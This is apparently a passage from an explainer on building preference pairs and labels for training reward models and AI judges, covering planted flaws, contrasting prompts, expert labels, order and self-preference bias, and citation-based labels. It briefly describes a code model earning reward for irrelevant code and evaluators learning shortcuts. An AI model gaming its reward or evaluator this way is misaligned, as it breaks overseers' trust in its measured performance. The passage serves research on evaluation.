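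Models do seem to learn something about programming from the pairs. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B directly on each dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 57.9% to 70.7%, more than any other dataset did. The same training lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%, although a Qwen model made a similar gain in programming without that loss.

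A change meant to damage a document may not make it worse. For example, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a program makes no difference if the two values are never equal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) checks for this by running tests. The researchers took 974 short programming problems and made altered versions of the correct solution to each, with one change per version, such as a swapped operator or a dropped condition. They kept an altered version only if it failed at least one hidden test that the original passed. This left 7,358 confirmed bugs across 726 of the problems.

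Models trained on these programs learned to judge one program at a time, but the same check works for pairs. A confirmed bug can still be hard to find. After fine-tuning, a small coding model recognized only 66% of the buggy programs it had not seen, and it wrongly called 20% of the correct ones buggy.

Memos have no hidden tests to confirm that an edit made them worse. Deleting the cost paragraph does no harm if the summary repeats the figure, and it may improve the memo if the figure was badly wrong. So someone has to check that the deleted fact was correct, that the goal requires it, and that it doesn't appear elsewhere in the memo.

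### Answering a different request

A loser can also be a good document that answers the wrong question. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues had a model answer a user's request, and this answer became the winner. The model then wrote a modified request, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to it, which became the loser. If the original request were for a memo to help the councillor vote, the loser might be a clear and accurate explanation of how flood barriers work. Both could be equally polished, so a judge would have to check them against the goal to find the winner.

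The label fails if the modified request is so close to the original that its answer serves both, or if the answer to the original request was poor. As a safeguard, the researchers had the judge they were training assess each pair up to 15 times. They kept one judgment that named the intended winner and discarded the pair if no judgment did. They then fine-tuned the original model on the judgments they kept and repeated the process with the improved judge.

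This filter probably removes many mislabeled pairs, but it also removes correctly labeled pairs that are too hard for the judge. Similarly, a judge trained with GRPO learns nothing from pairs it always gets wrong. Later rounds can recover some of the hard pairs, because a better judge picks the intended winner more often.

The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged correctly before and after training.

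| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Five rounds on constructed pairs | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human-labelled pairs (HelpSteer2) | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

Constructed pairs gave a better overall score than human labels in this comparison, but human labels raised the reasoning score more. Constructed pairs raised it by only 2.5 points, even though the researchers had selected 20,582 requests that called for reasoning. The largest gain was on Chat Hard. Many losers in that category are answers to a different but related instruction, so the judge may have improved partly because the test pairs were built in a similar way to the training pairs.

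*CodeScaler* (2026) uses a blunter version of the idea. It trains a reward model for code on 52,574 pairs in which the winner passed every test and the loser failed at least one. It then augments about 30% of the data with losers that solved a different problem, chosen at random. The labels on these added pairs are almost certainly right. The pairs teach the reward model only to check that the code addresses the problem, but that check matters in reinforcement learning, where the model writing the code might otherwise earn high rewards for irrelevant code.

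### Asking one model for a good and a bad version

In 2023, developers who wanted labels without human judges usually had a model write two answers to the same prompt and asked a model which was better. The two answers were often so similar that the verdict was mostly noise. In one example from *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a user wanted to spread a damaging claim about someone. Both answers helped, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better.

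Yang and colleagues made the answers differ on purpose by giving the model two versions of each prompt, one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. They labelled the reply to the first version as the winner. For the same user, the first reply warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, while the second encouraged the user to go ahead.

The label is correct only if the model follows its instructions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that models can misunderstand instructions and that their output is partly random, so the reply to the good prompt may not be better. The paper's method therefore also has the model score both replies.

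Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on pairs made in each way, then asked people to compare the resulting models. In the table, the two ratings in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 means no preference.

| Task | Contrasting prompts vs. ordinary pairs, 7B model making the data | The same, 30B model making the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 vs. 3.38 | 4.71 vs. 4.29 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 vs. 3.12 | 4.51 vs. 4.49 |
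| Story outlines | 5.97 vs. 3.03 | 4.76 vs. 4.24 |

Contrasting prompts helped a lot when the small model generated the data but very little when the larger one did, probably because the larger model was better at judging ordinary pairs. Today's models are far better judges than either, so this method is probably most useful for goals that AI judges still assess badly.

### Backing the stronger writer

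Another approach is to label a pair by who wrote each document. In ALMoST, a method from 2023, Kim and colleagues assumed that answers from larger models with more and better examples in their prompts would beat answers from smaller models with fewer. For the flood barrier, this might mean pairing a memo from a large model given the engineers' costings with one from a small model given only the topic.

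Even if the stronger writer usually produces the better memo, many pairs can be labeled wrongly. If it does so 80% of the time, a fifth of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels become more likely as the two writers get closer in ability. But if the writers are far apart, the losing memos contain mostly the mistakes of weak models, which may be little help in learning to judge memos from strong ones.

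An expert can take the place of the stronger model. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling. It is a benchmark for testing reward models, built from 118 counselling cases of six sessions each. The winner in each of its 6,948 pairs is the counsellor's original reply. The loser is written by a model prompted to include a subtle fault that only an expert would notice, such as failing to listen or devaluing the client. The researchers removed model replies whose length differed greatly from the counsellor's, as well as pairs in which the loser was obviously bad.

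Three licensed practitioners independently judged 200 of the pairs and could not call a tie. They chose the intended winner in 86%, 92% and 94% of cases, and their majority vote matched the label in 96%. All three agreed on 84% of the pairs. If these percentages are exact, all three chose the intended winner in 80% of the pairs and two of the three did in 16%. In the remaining 4%, or eight pairs, all three chose the other document, which suggests that those labels were wrong rather than debatable. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 280 wrong labels, although a sample of 200 is also consistent with half or twice as many.

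This is a good result for such a delicate task, but it doesn't show that experts write better replies than models do, because the models were told to write faulty ones. Some of the winning replies also come from simulated cases rather than real counsellors. A developer who paired experts' memos with models' best attempts would be assuming that the experts' memos are better, which is a much less safe assumption and becomes less safe as models improve.

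### Traces of the construction

The way a developer makes a pair often leaves a shortcut in the documents, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the goal asks for. *RM-R1* reports shortcuts in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a set of about 80,000 pairs. In the pairs from one source, the losers consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn, and the winners never did. The losers were also usually conversations of several turns, while the winners had only one. These pairs made up about 30% of the dataset and mostly concerned mathematics and code, but an evaluator could label them correctly without checking either. The researchers left them all out.

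Traces are easy to learn because they appear in every pair, while any one real flaw appears in only a few. Suppose four memos each lose a different fact (the cost, the flood risk, the alternatives or the deadline), and every deletion leaves a double blank line. The simple reward model from the previous section starts with all its weights at zero and trains once on each pair. With a learning rate of 0.1, it then penalizes the blank line by 0.19 and rewards each fact by only about 0.05. If training continues until the blank line alone produces a score difference of 3, the push falls to about 0.05. By then the model learns very little about costs or flood risks, and it will be nearly useless on real memos, which don't have these blank lines.

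Developers can prevent some traces when they write the instructions. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which describes planting bugs to train models that repair software, has the model add one realistic bug in a single continuous edit. The instructions forbid comments, log messages, to-do notes or variable names that would reveal the bug. Yang and colleagues kept their good and bad prompts as alike as possible, sometimes changing only "harmless" to "harmful", so that the replies would differ in little else. They found that this often helped more than making the prompts more extreme.

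Treating both documents alike also helps. If a model rewrites the loser after damaging it, the same model should rewrite the winner, or the evaluator may learn to recognize that model's prose. The evaluator may also learn to pick the winner by position if the undamaged document always comes first. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues randomized the order and trained on equal numbers of judgments for each position.

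A stronger remedy is to use each document once as a winner and once as a loser. In the modified-request recipe, the answer to the modified request loses under the original request, but it should win under the modified one. If the dataset includes both comparisons, the documents alone can't predict the label, so the evaluator has to use the goal. For pairs that can't be reversed, a developer can train a simple classifier on surface features such as length, headings and punctuation. If it picks the winner much more than half the time, the construction has probably introduced surface differences between winners and losers.

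A developer who plants a flaw knows why the loser should lose, so they can check a generative judge's reasons as well as its verdict. Lai and colleagues rewarded a judge only when it named the labelled winner and a second model found that its reasons matched a reference explanation. With this reward, 29.2% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts on a set of human-labelled pairs had mismatched reasons, compared with 46.9% when they rewarded the verdict alone. For most of their data, they needed another model to write the reference explanation from the label, but for a constructed pair, a record of the edit could serve instead.

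### Flaws unlike those in real documents

A planted flaw can make a document worse but be one that no real writer would produce. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the harmful reply encouraged the user while stating openly that the claim had no justification. Bad advice usually sounds more reasonable than that. Few officials would write a funding memo that leaves out money entirely. They are more likely to give an old figure or omit the running costs, and an evaluator trained only to check for a cost paragraph would miss both faults.

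The modified-request recipe gives some indirect evidence of how well the training carries over. The judge improved less on answers that nobody had made worse on purpose. Its RewardBench score rose by 13 points, but its accuracy on human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 rose only from 65.5% to 71.0%, and its agreement with people on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. MT-Bench may have left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 scored only 79.1%.

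What a judge learns also depends on the kind of loser. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained a judge on pairs made from mathematics problems, in which the winner had the right final answer and the loser a wrong one. This raised the reasoning score from 78.5 to 83.0 but left the Chat Hard score unchanged, whereas training on modified reasoning requests raised Chat Hard from 58.9 to 70.6. Pairs built from coding requests raised the safety score from 69.2 to 85.3, a gain that had little to do with the planted flaws and probably came from general practice at comparing answers.

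The most direct remedy is to copy flaws from real documents. Zhou and colleagues took 21 categories of flaws from a review of bad experiences reported by therapy clients. Each category accounts for between 4.4% and 5.4% of the flaws in their pairs, but real counsellors presumably make some of these mistakes much more often than others. An evaluator trained on these pairs could therefore give too much weight to rare flaws.

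Developers can also mix planted flaws with natural ones. The data for *Themis* (2026), a family of reward models for code, include 54,969 pairs with planted bugs, along with repairs of faulty programs from coding contests and changes that programmers made to software on GitHub. Where an automatic test exists, a model's own failed attempts can also serve as the losing documents, as in *CodeScaler*. These contain natural mistakes that a model actually makes, though the next model may make different ones.

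### A recipe for the flood-barrier memos

Suppose a developer wants to construct pairs that teach an evaluator to judge council memos. The developer starts with a full memo about a flood barrier. It gives the barrier's cost, the flood risk with and without it, and the alternatives, and it explains how the gates work. An official who knows the project checks the facts. The developer then makes two versions of the memo, each missing a different paragraph of about the same length.

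| Version | Missing paragraph | Goal: help the councillor decide on the funding | Goal: explain to residents how the barrier works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost version | How the gates work | Winner | Loser |
| Gates version | The cost | Loser | Winner |

Each version is missing a paragraph, so an awkward gap is as likely in one as in the other. Each version wins for one reader and loses for the other. If the evaluator learned to pick the shorter version or the one with more headings, it would get only one of the two labels right. To get both right, it has to identify which paragraph each reader needs.

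The rest of the procedure is mostly checking:

1. Search both versions for leftovers. The gates version must not mention the cost in its summary or refer to "the figure above", and the cost version must not explain the gates in a caption.
2. Have one model smooth the prose of both versions, with instructions not to add or remove any facts. Then compare the facts with the original again, because a model may restore a missing figure or invent one.
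3. Show a sample of the pairs, in random order, to people who know council business but not how the developer made the pairs. If they agree on the intended loser, correct the label or drop the pair. If they disagree with each other, the missing paragraph may matter less than the developer thought.
4. Repeat the process with other subjects, such as bus lanes and libraries, and with other missing facts, so that the evaluator can't succeed just by searching for a price.

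Some flaws, such as a cost figure that is ten years out of date, are bad for every reader, so switching the goal won't reverse the label. For these, the developer can match the harmful edit in the loser with a harmless edit in the winner. If the full memo gives the current cost as £12 million, the loser might give the old estimate of £7 million, while the winner keeps £12 million but writes a date in a different format. Each copy then has one altered number, but only the change in the loser would mislead the councillor.

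To choose which flaws to plant, the developer can read old memos that councillors sent back and count how often each flaw appears. If most had outdated costs and only a few had no costs at all, the constructed pairs should follow roughly the same proportions. The returned memos, paired with their corrected versions, also give the evaluator real flaws to learn from. The developer can hold some of these pairs back to test whether training on planted flaws has worked.

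## How do people and AI judges pick the winner between existing documents?

Most documents that developers want to compare already exist, and nobody has planted a flaw in them. Someone has to read both documents in a pair and decide which serves the goal better. For some goals, experts agree on the winner only slightly more often than they would by chance, so the method of collecting their labels matters a lot.

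### Expert labels for research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Although it is a test set rather than training data, it shows what is needed to get clear winners when nobody can check the answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals as if choosing projects to mentor in a four-month fellowship. For each question, four of them read the proposals and scored each one from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, without having to reach a consensus.

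Two people who have just talked may agree because one persuaded the other. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who weren't part of the conversation. The table shows how often these researchers agreed about proposals for the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
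| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would agree half the time, so only the 68% is clearly better than chance. Discussion on its own didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels went from 53% to 49%. Perhaps the conversations worked partly by changing who felt confident, because a researcher who learns they misread a proposal has good reason to stop reporting strong confidence. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so pooling opinions doesn't explain the gain. The 68% comes from only 58 preferences, though, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way.

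Baig and colleagues next kept only preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores. Among confident, post-discussion judgments, this raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 preferences. To get more, they also paired proposals written for different questions, which they could do because everyone had used the same five-point scale. Usually nobody outside the original conversation had scored both proposals in such a pair, so they estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal from the researchers in the opposing pairs and checking which was higher. On these pairs, the two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

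This left 166 pairs, and a single proposal appeared in 40 of them. The researchers then capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the final benchmark to 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement rate of 77%. That estimate depends on the arbitrary choice of which repeated pairs to drop, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when they chose at random. Baig and colleagues also made a more conventional estimate of 83% from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

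Four researchers compared three proposals on each of 45 questions, making 540 comparisons, and only 19 of those produced a winner clear enough to pass the confidence and gap filters. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 final labels, so a model's score on TASTE partly reflects how well it matches that person's preferences. Because the filters removed close calls, the benchmark doesn't measure how well people or models judge them, although they probably take up most of a real selection meeting.

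Skipping these steps can make a study's results impossible to interpret. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare proposals written by people with proposals written by a model, but did not record confidence or hold discussions. Each kind of proposal won about half the time. Because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, the result would have looked much the same whether the two kinds were equally good or one was better.

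### Why the experts disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
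| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or unfamiliar earlier work, and a short conversation can clear up many of those. It is less likely to settle the 44% that came from having different expectations or weighing criteria differently. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Both kept their rankings even though they understood each other's views.

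A more precise goal could have settled that disagreement. If the goal had been to find the most original project, or the one that two fellows were most likely to finish, at least one of those who disagreed would have had to change their answer. But no wording of the goal can settle whether an untested technique will work. For disagreements of that kind, the researchers suggest giving people proposals from their own narrow specialism.

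The same distinction applies to the council memos. If two officials disagree because one missed the cost listed in an annex, they should talk. If one cares about cost and the other about clear writing, the developer hasn't specified the goal well enough. If they disagree about whether the barrier would survive a major storm, the label is a forecast, and the developer may want to leave the pair out.

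### How AI judges did on the same proposals

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking means very little. Even the top score is weak evidence by itself, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would reach 60% about half the time.

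There are better reasons to think Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. As it spent more effort reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it compared the proposals and from 46% to 58% when it rated them one at a time. It also matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it matched only 31%. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to judge each proposal as a piece of research and not by how well it answered the question, but the models often ignored them. In 42% of the models' written justifications for these pairs, the verdict depended mainly on fit to the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs per model. Fit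 to the question is a sensible criterion, but the labels were based on a different one.

The models also gave little weight to novelty, which the researchers valued. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' opinions about novelty correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices. The models' choices followed their opinions about importance, which predicted the researchers' choices poorly. Training on contrast pairs seems well suited to fixing a problem like this, since the models can already recognize novelty fairly well and training only has to change how much weight they give it.

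The way the proposals were made may also have lowered the scores. Opus 4.6 graded its own early drafts and kept the best one in every four, so it had removed most proposals with weaknesses it could detect before any researcher read them. The remaining differences in quality would tend to be ones that this model, and perhaps others like it, can't detect.

One objection to the comparison is that neither side had much time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models had only the text and the instructions, with nobody to consult. The lack of discussion may matter most, because the researchers also did poorly without it. Under the same confidence and gap filters, their scores from before the discussion agreed on only 59% of pairs from different questions. That figure isn't directly comparable with a model's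 accuracy, because both sets of scores were noisier than the final labels. Still, the 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, so it shouldn't be taken as what one expert would achieve alone.

Nine of the 19 models tested came out after Fable 5, and all nine scored below its 60%, including Claude Opus 5 at 51%.

Models look much stronger when they are tested on the results of their research choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt's result with less than half as much computing, although the estimate of its advantage ranges from 1.15 to 4.37 times. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance, so it doesn't test whether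 a model can tell which problem is worth working on. It also gives the model feedback after each experiment, which a judge reading two proposals never gets. Still, a low score on TASTE means that a model failed to predict what ten researchers preferred, and some of those preferences may turn out to be wrong. That is one reason developers also use later outcomes, such as citations, as labels.

### AI judges for training text

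No group of experts could read enough web pages to decide what a language model should train on, so developers use AI judges. QuRating, the 2024 method mentioned earlier, first had GPT-3.5-turbo compare texts two at a time on one of four qualities: writing style, required expertise, the amount of facts and trivia, and educational value. It then trained a much smaller model on these comparisons to score each text on each quality. The smaller model needed little enough compute to run on a collection of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

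The developers used different scores to select sets of 30 billion tokens and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. Taking only the highest-scoring pages made the selection too uniform. Drawing pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be chosen, worked better. Selecting by the educational value scores produced the best model, which performed about as well as one trained for 50% more steps on randomly chosen text. These models were small by today's standards, but training them tested the labels in the most useful way, by measuring how well a model performs after training on the selected documents.

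Unlike most contrast pairs, the comparisons in QuRating use the same goal for every web page, so any two pages can be compared. The arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score is therefore the same for all pages, and a developer can rank the entire collection on one list.

MuRating, from 2025, extended the approach to 17 languages. Its developers combined the verdicts of several English-language raters into one set of pairwise labels, then translated the texts and kept the labels. They trained a single multilingual rater on these pairs, including pairs whose two texts were in different languages. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the rater's selections did better on average than models trained on selections by QuRating's rater and others, especially on tests of knowledge. Keeping the labels assumes that translation doesn't change which text is better, which is reasonable for factual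 content but doubtful for style, since a good translator can improve a clumsy text. The developers also found that their rater selected too little narrative writing, as one would expect if the English raters had undervalued stories.

### Putting different searches on one scale

In a search engine, the goal changes with every query, so comparison scores from different queries aren't on the same scale, as with the flood and bus-lane memos described earlier. Scoring every page separately would give a common scale, but a coarse one with many ties.

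People's comparisons and ratings also complement each other, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both compared and rated the same images. Their comparisons were more consistent than their ratings on all four measures, with the widest gaps on subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The study therefore used the comparisons to order the images and set the score levels using ratings the experts agreed on.

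*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with AI judges. In the first stage, the judge rates ten pages at a time, each from −5 to 5. The method keeps only the differences between the ratings, which a sigmoid turns into 45 preferences, one for each pair of pages. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such groups then gives each page a score that can be compared only with the scores of other pages for the same query.

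In the second stage, the judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each page, ordered from least to most strict: whether it is on topic, has useful information, discusses the particular thing the user asked about, answers the user's question directly, and covers the subject in depth.

To combine the stages, Schmidt and colleagues borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory. Two students who took different exams can be placed on one scale if both exams contained some of the same questions. Here the pages take the exam, and all queries share the five questions. The chance that a page with comparison score *s* passes a question is

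*P*(pass) = sigmoid(*γ*(*τs* + *α* − *β*)).

The question's difficulty, *β*, and how sharply it separates good pages from bad ones, *γ*, are the same for every query, but each query has its own shift, *α*, and stretch, *τ*. Fitting sets all four to match the judge's answers as closely as possible. The page's calibrated score is then *τs* + *α*.

Suppose two queries each have a stretch of 1 and a best page with a comparison score of 1.5. In the researchers' main test, the question about direct answers had a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16.

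| Query | Comparison score | Shift | Calibrated score | Chance of answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several good pages exist | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 82% |
| No good page exists | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 12% |

The comparisons alone can't be used to rank these pages against each other, because each is only the best of its own group. The scale of the scores also varied about threefold between queries, so the same score difference could reflect a large quality gap for one query and a small one for another.

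To check the results, Schmidt and colleagues paid 46 people with degrees in the relevant subjects to grade 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. For individual documents, the calibrated scores correlated with one panel's grades at 0.792, about the same as a second panel's grades did (0.773). When people found one document useful and another not, the calibrated scores ranked the useful one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' existing relevance labels. The existing labels did badly partly because they allow only two grades, which produces many ties.

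Calibration never changes the order of the pages within a query, so it can't correct a comparison the judge got wrong. The yes-or-no questions also have to suit the goal. Tests with fifteen other sets of questions led to the same conclusions about which search system was better, unless the questions ignored the query or were all very easy or all very hard. Council memos would need their own set, perhaps ranging from "Is it about the decision?" to "Could the councillor vote after reading nothing else?"

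The common scale lets someone building contrast pairs set one standard for a clear winner. After calibration, a rule such as "keep pairs that differ by at least two points" means roughly the same thing for every query. With raw comparison scores, the same rule would keep too many pairs from some queries and too few from others.

### Order bias and the swap check

Many AI judges are influenced by which document they read first, a tendency called order bias. The usual check is to run the comparison again with the documents swapped. If the judge picks the first document both times, its verdicts reflect the order more than the content.

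Suppose a judge slightly prefers Memo A, by 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but also adds 1 to the score of whichever memo comes first. With A first, the difference is 1.4, and the judge gives A an 80% chance of being better. With B first, the difference is −0.6, and A's chance falls to 35%. The first run exaggerates the preference for A and the second reverses it, but their average is 58%, close to the 60% the judge would give without the bias. A developer who wants only clear winners can discard any pair on which the two verdicts conflict.

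Some of the change after a swap is random, because a judge may give a different answer when it sees the same prompt again. Baig and colleagues measured both effects on TASTE. The table shows how far each judge's stated probability moved on average, in percentage points.

| Judge | Same order again | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 17 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 11 | 11 |
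| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 24 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 16 | 25 |

Swapping the proposals and repeating the prompt each moved Muse Spark's answers by 11 points, so there is no sign that the order mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers moved about twice as far after a swap as after a repeat, which suggests order bias. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's inconsistency was noise, but without the repeated prompts a developer might have blamed it on order.

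Judges that were more sensitive to order also tended to match fewer of the researchers' labels (a correlation of −0.46), even though Baig and colleagues had averaged over both orders. Averaging removes a steady bias towards one position, but a judge that can't tell which proposal is better will be easily swayed by position, and its average will still be close to a guess.

A judge can pass the swap check by giving the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. A judge that flips a coin each time will pass on half of all pairs, and half of those verdicts will be wrong. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its two answers are independent, it will be right twice on 36% of pairs and wrong twice on 16%. Keeping only the consistent pairs raises accuracy from 60% to 69% but discards nearly half the data. The real gain is usually smaller, because a judge that misunderstands a proposal will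 probably misunderstand it in both positions.

When a prompt contains more than two documents, there are too many possible orders to try them all. When Opus 4.6 graded the early drafts for TASTE, Baig and colleagues shuffled the questions and proposals to make five versions of each grading task, then took each draft's median rating.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

Swapping the order of the documents doesn't correct a bias that favours the same document in either position. The best-known example is self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. If a model judges its own flood memo against one written by an official, it may pick its own in both orders, and the swap check would miss the bias.

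A judge may often pick its own work because it is biased or because its work is better. Comparing its choices with those of people, or of other judges, on the same pairs helps tell which. If people prefer the model's memos in 55% of pairs and the model prefers them in 70%, the 15-point difference remains to be explained.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng investigated one explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models more often than chance. When they fine-tuned models to recognize their own text better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion. Those models are now very old, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current ones. The mechanism remains plausible, because a judge can prefer the phrasing it would have produced without identifying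 the memo as its own.

Self-preference does the most harm when the two documents in a pair have different authors. In TASTE, Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in each pair, so a general preference for its own prose would have helped both equally. Length canceled out in the same way in the three-feature example. A developer can get the same effect by pairing two documents from one writer. Where that isn't possible, a judge from a different model family is the obvious substitute. Schmidt and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested whether their scores had selected better documents than the old labels. They used three judges from outside the model family of the judge that had produced the scores. These judges preferred the new selection on 78% of the queries they could decide in one group of benchmarks and 88% in another.

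Using a judge from a different model family is only a partial safeguard, since models trained on much the same web text, and sometimes on each other's answers, may share preferences. Schmidt and colleagues also had two human search specialists compare the selections without knowing which was which. On the 134 queries where the specialists agreed, they preferred the new selection 90% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the AI verdicts, although excluding the queries where the specialists disagreed makes the result look more decisive. For council memos, the rewriting step from the flood-barrier recipe can also test whether style affected the verdict. If the winner changes after a third model rewrites both documents, the judge was probably responding to the style.

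## Can later outcomes pick the winner?

A developer can make contrast pairs without hiring a judge by comparing records of how past documents fared and labelling the one that did better as the winner. For example, a council's archive may hold hundreds of old memos, with records of how often other officials quoted each one, how readers rated it, and whether the committee sent it back for more work. Researchers have mostly tried this method with scientific papers, whose citations, reader votes and review scores are often public.

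Labels based on later outcomes are cheap and plentiful, and they can reflect the reactions of far more people than a developer could hire. But an outcome is a proxy for the goal. For example, officials may quote a memo because it helped someone decide, or because its subject is controversial.

### Citations as labels

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to label 720,341 pairs of papers, a dataset called SciJudgeBench. The papers were drawn from 2.1 million posted up to 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. Raw citation counts favour older papers and papers in large fields, so the two papers in each pair came from the same subcategory, such as computer vision, and appeared at about the same time.

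The winner needed at least 8 more citations than the loser, and the gap had to be at least 30% of the winner's count. A paper with 20 citations can be paired with one that has 12, but a paper with 100 can't be paired with one that has 75, because the gap is only 25%. The minimum gap removes many, but not all, of the pairs in which the winner was just lucky. If two papers each had an expected count of eight citations, and citations arrived independently, their counts would still differ by eight or more about 6% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because cited papers tend to attract more citations.

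The evaluator, Scientific Judge, is a generative model that takes the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained versions of it from eight open models using GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts. Their main test has 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the winner's count. None of the papers in the test appear in the training data.

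| Source of the test labels | Pairs | 4B model, before and after training | 30B model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
| Peer reviewers' ratings | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |

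GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without special training. The 30B model scored 1.1 points higher, a lead of 11 pairs. That is too few to say which model is better, but catching up is impressive for such a small model.

A model could do well on older papers by remembering which ones became famous. The 2025 papers help rule this out, especially the 194 pairs from September to December, whose papers appeared after both base models were released. Both models gained 11.9 points on those pairs. A 30B version trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. The biology gains are only five and nine pairs, so they could be luck.

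The peer-review test uses submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. It is easy because the papers come from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and the two in a pair typically differ by about 6 points on a ten-point scale. The attention test uses Altmetric scores, which count mentions in places such as news stories, social media and policy documents.

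### Consistency or judgment?

Tong and colleagues used the swap check, counting a pair as correct only if the judge named the winner in both orders. A judge that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0%. A judge that ignored the order but chose by something irrelevant, such as which title came first alphabetically, would score about 50%. A model can therefore raise its score a lot just by becoming consistent.

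The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Since 5.3% is far below chance, the untrained model must usually have picked the document in the same position both times or failed to give a readable answer. Consistency alone could have raised its score to 50%, which is 45 of the 57 points it gained.

Ordinary accuracy gives half credit for a pair that the judge gets right in only one order. Tong and colleagues don't report it, but it must be between the strict score, *s*, and (1 + *s*)/2. It is at the low end if the judge got every pair that failed strict scoring wrong in both orders, and at the high end if it got each of those pairs right in one order.

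| Model | Strict score, before and after | Possible ordinary accuracy before | Possible ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
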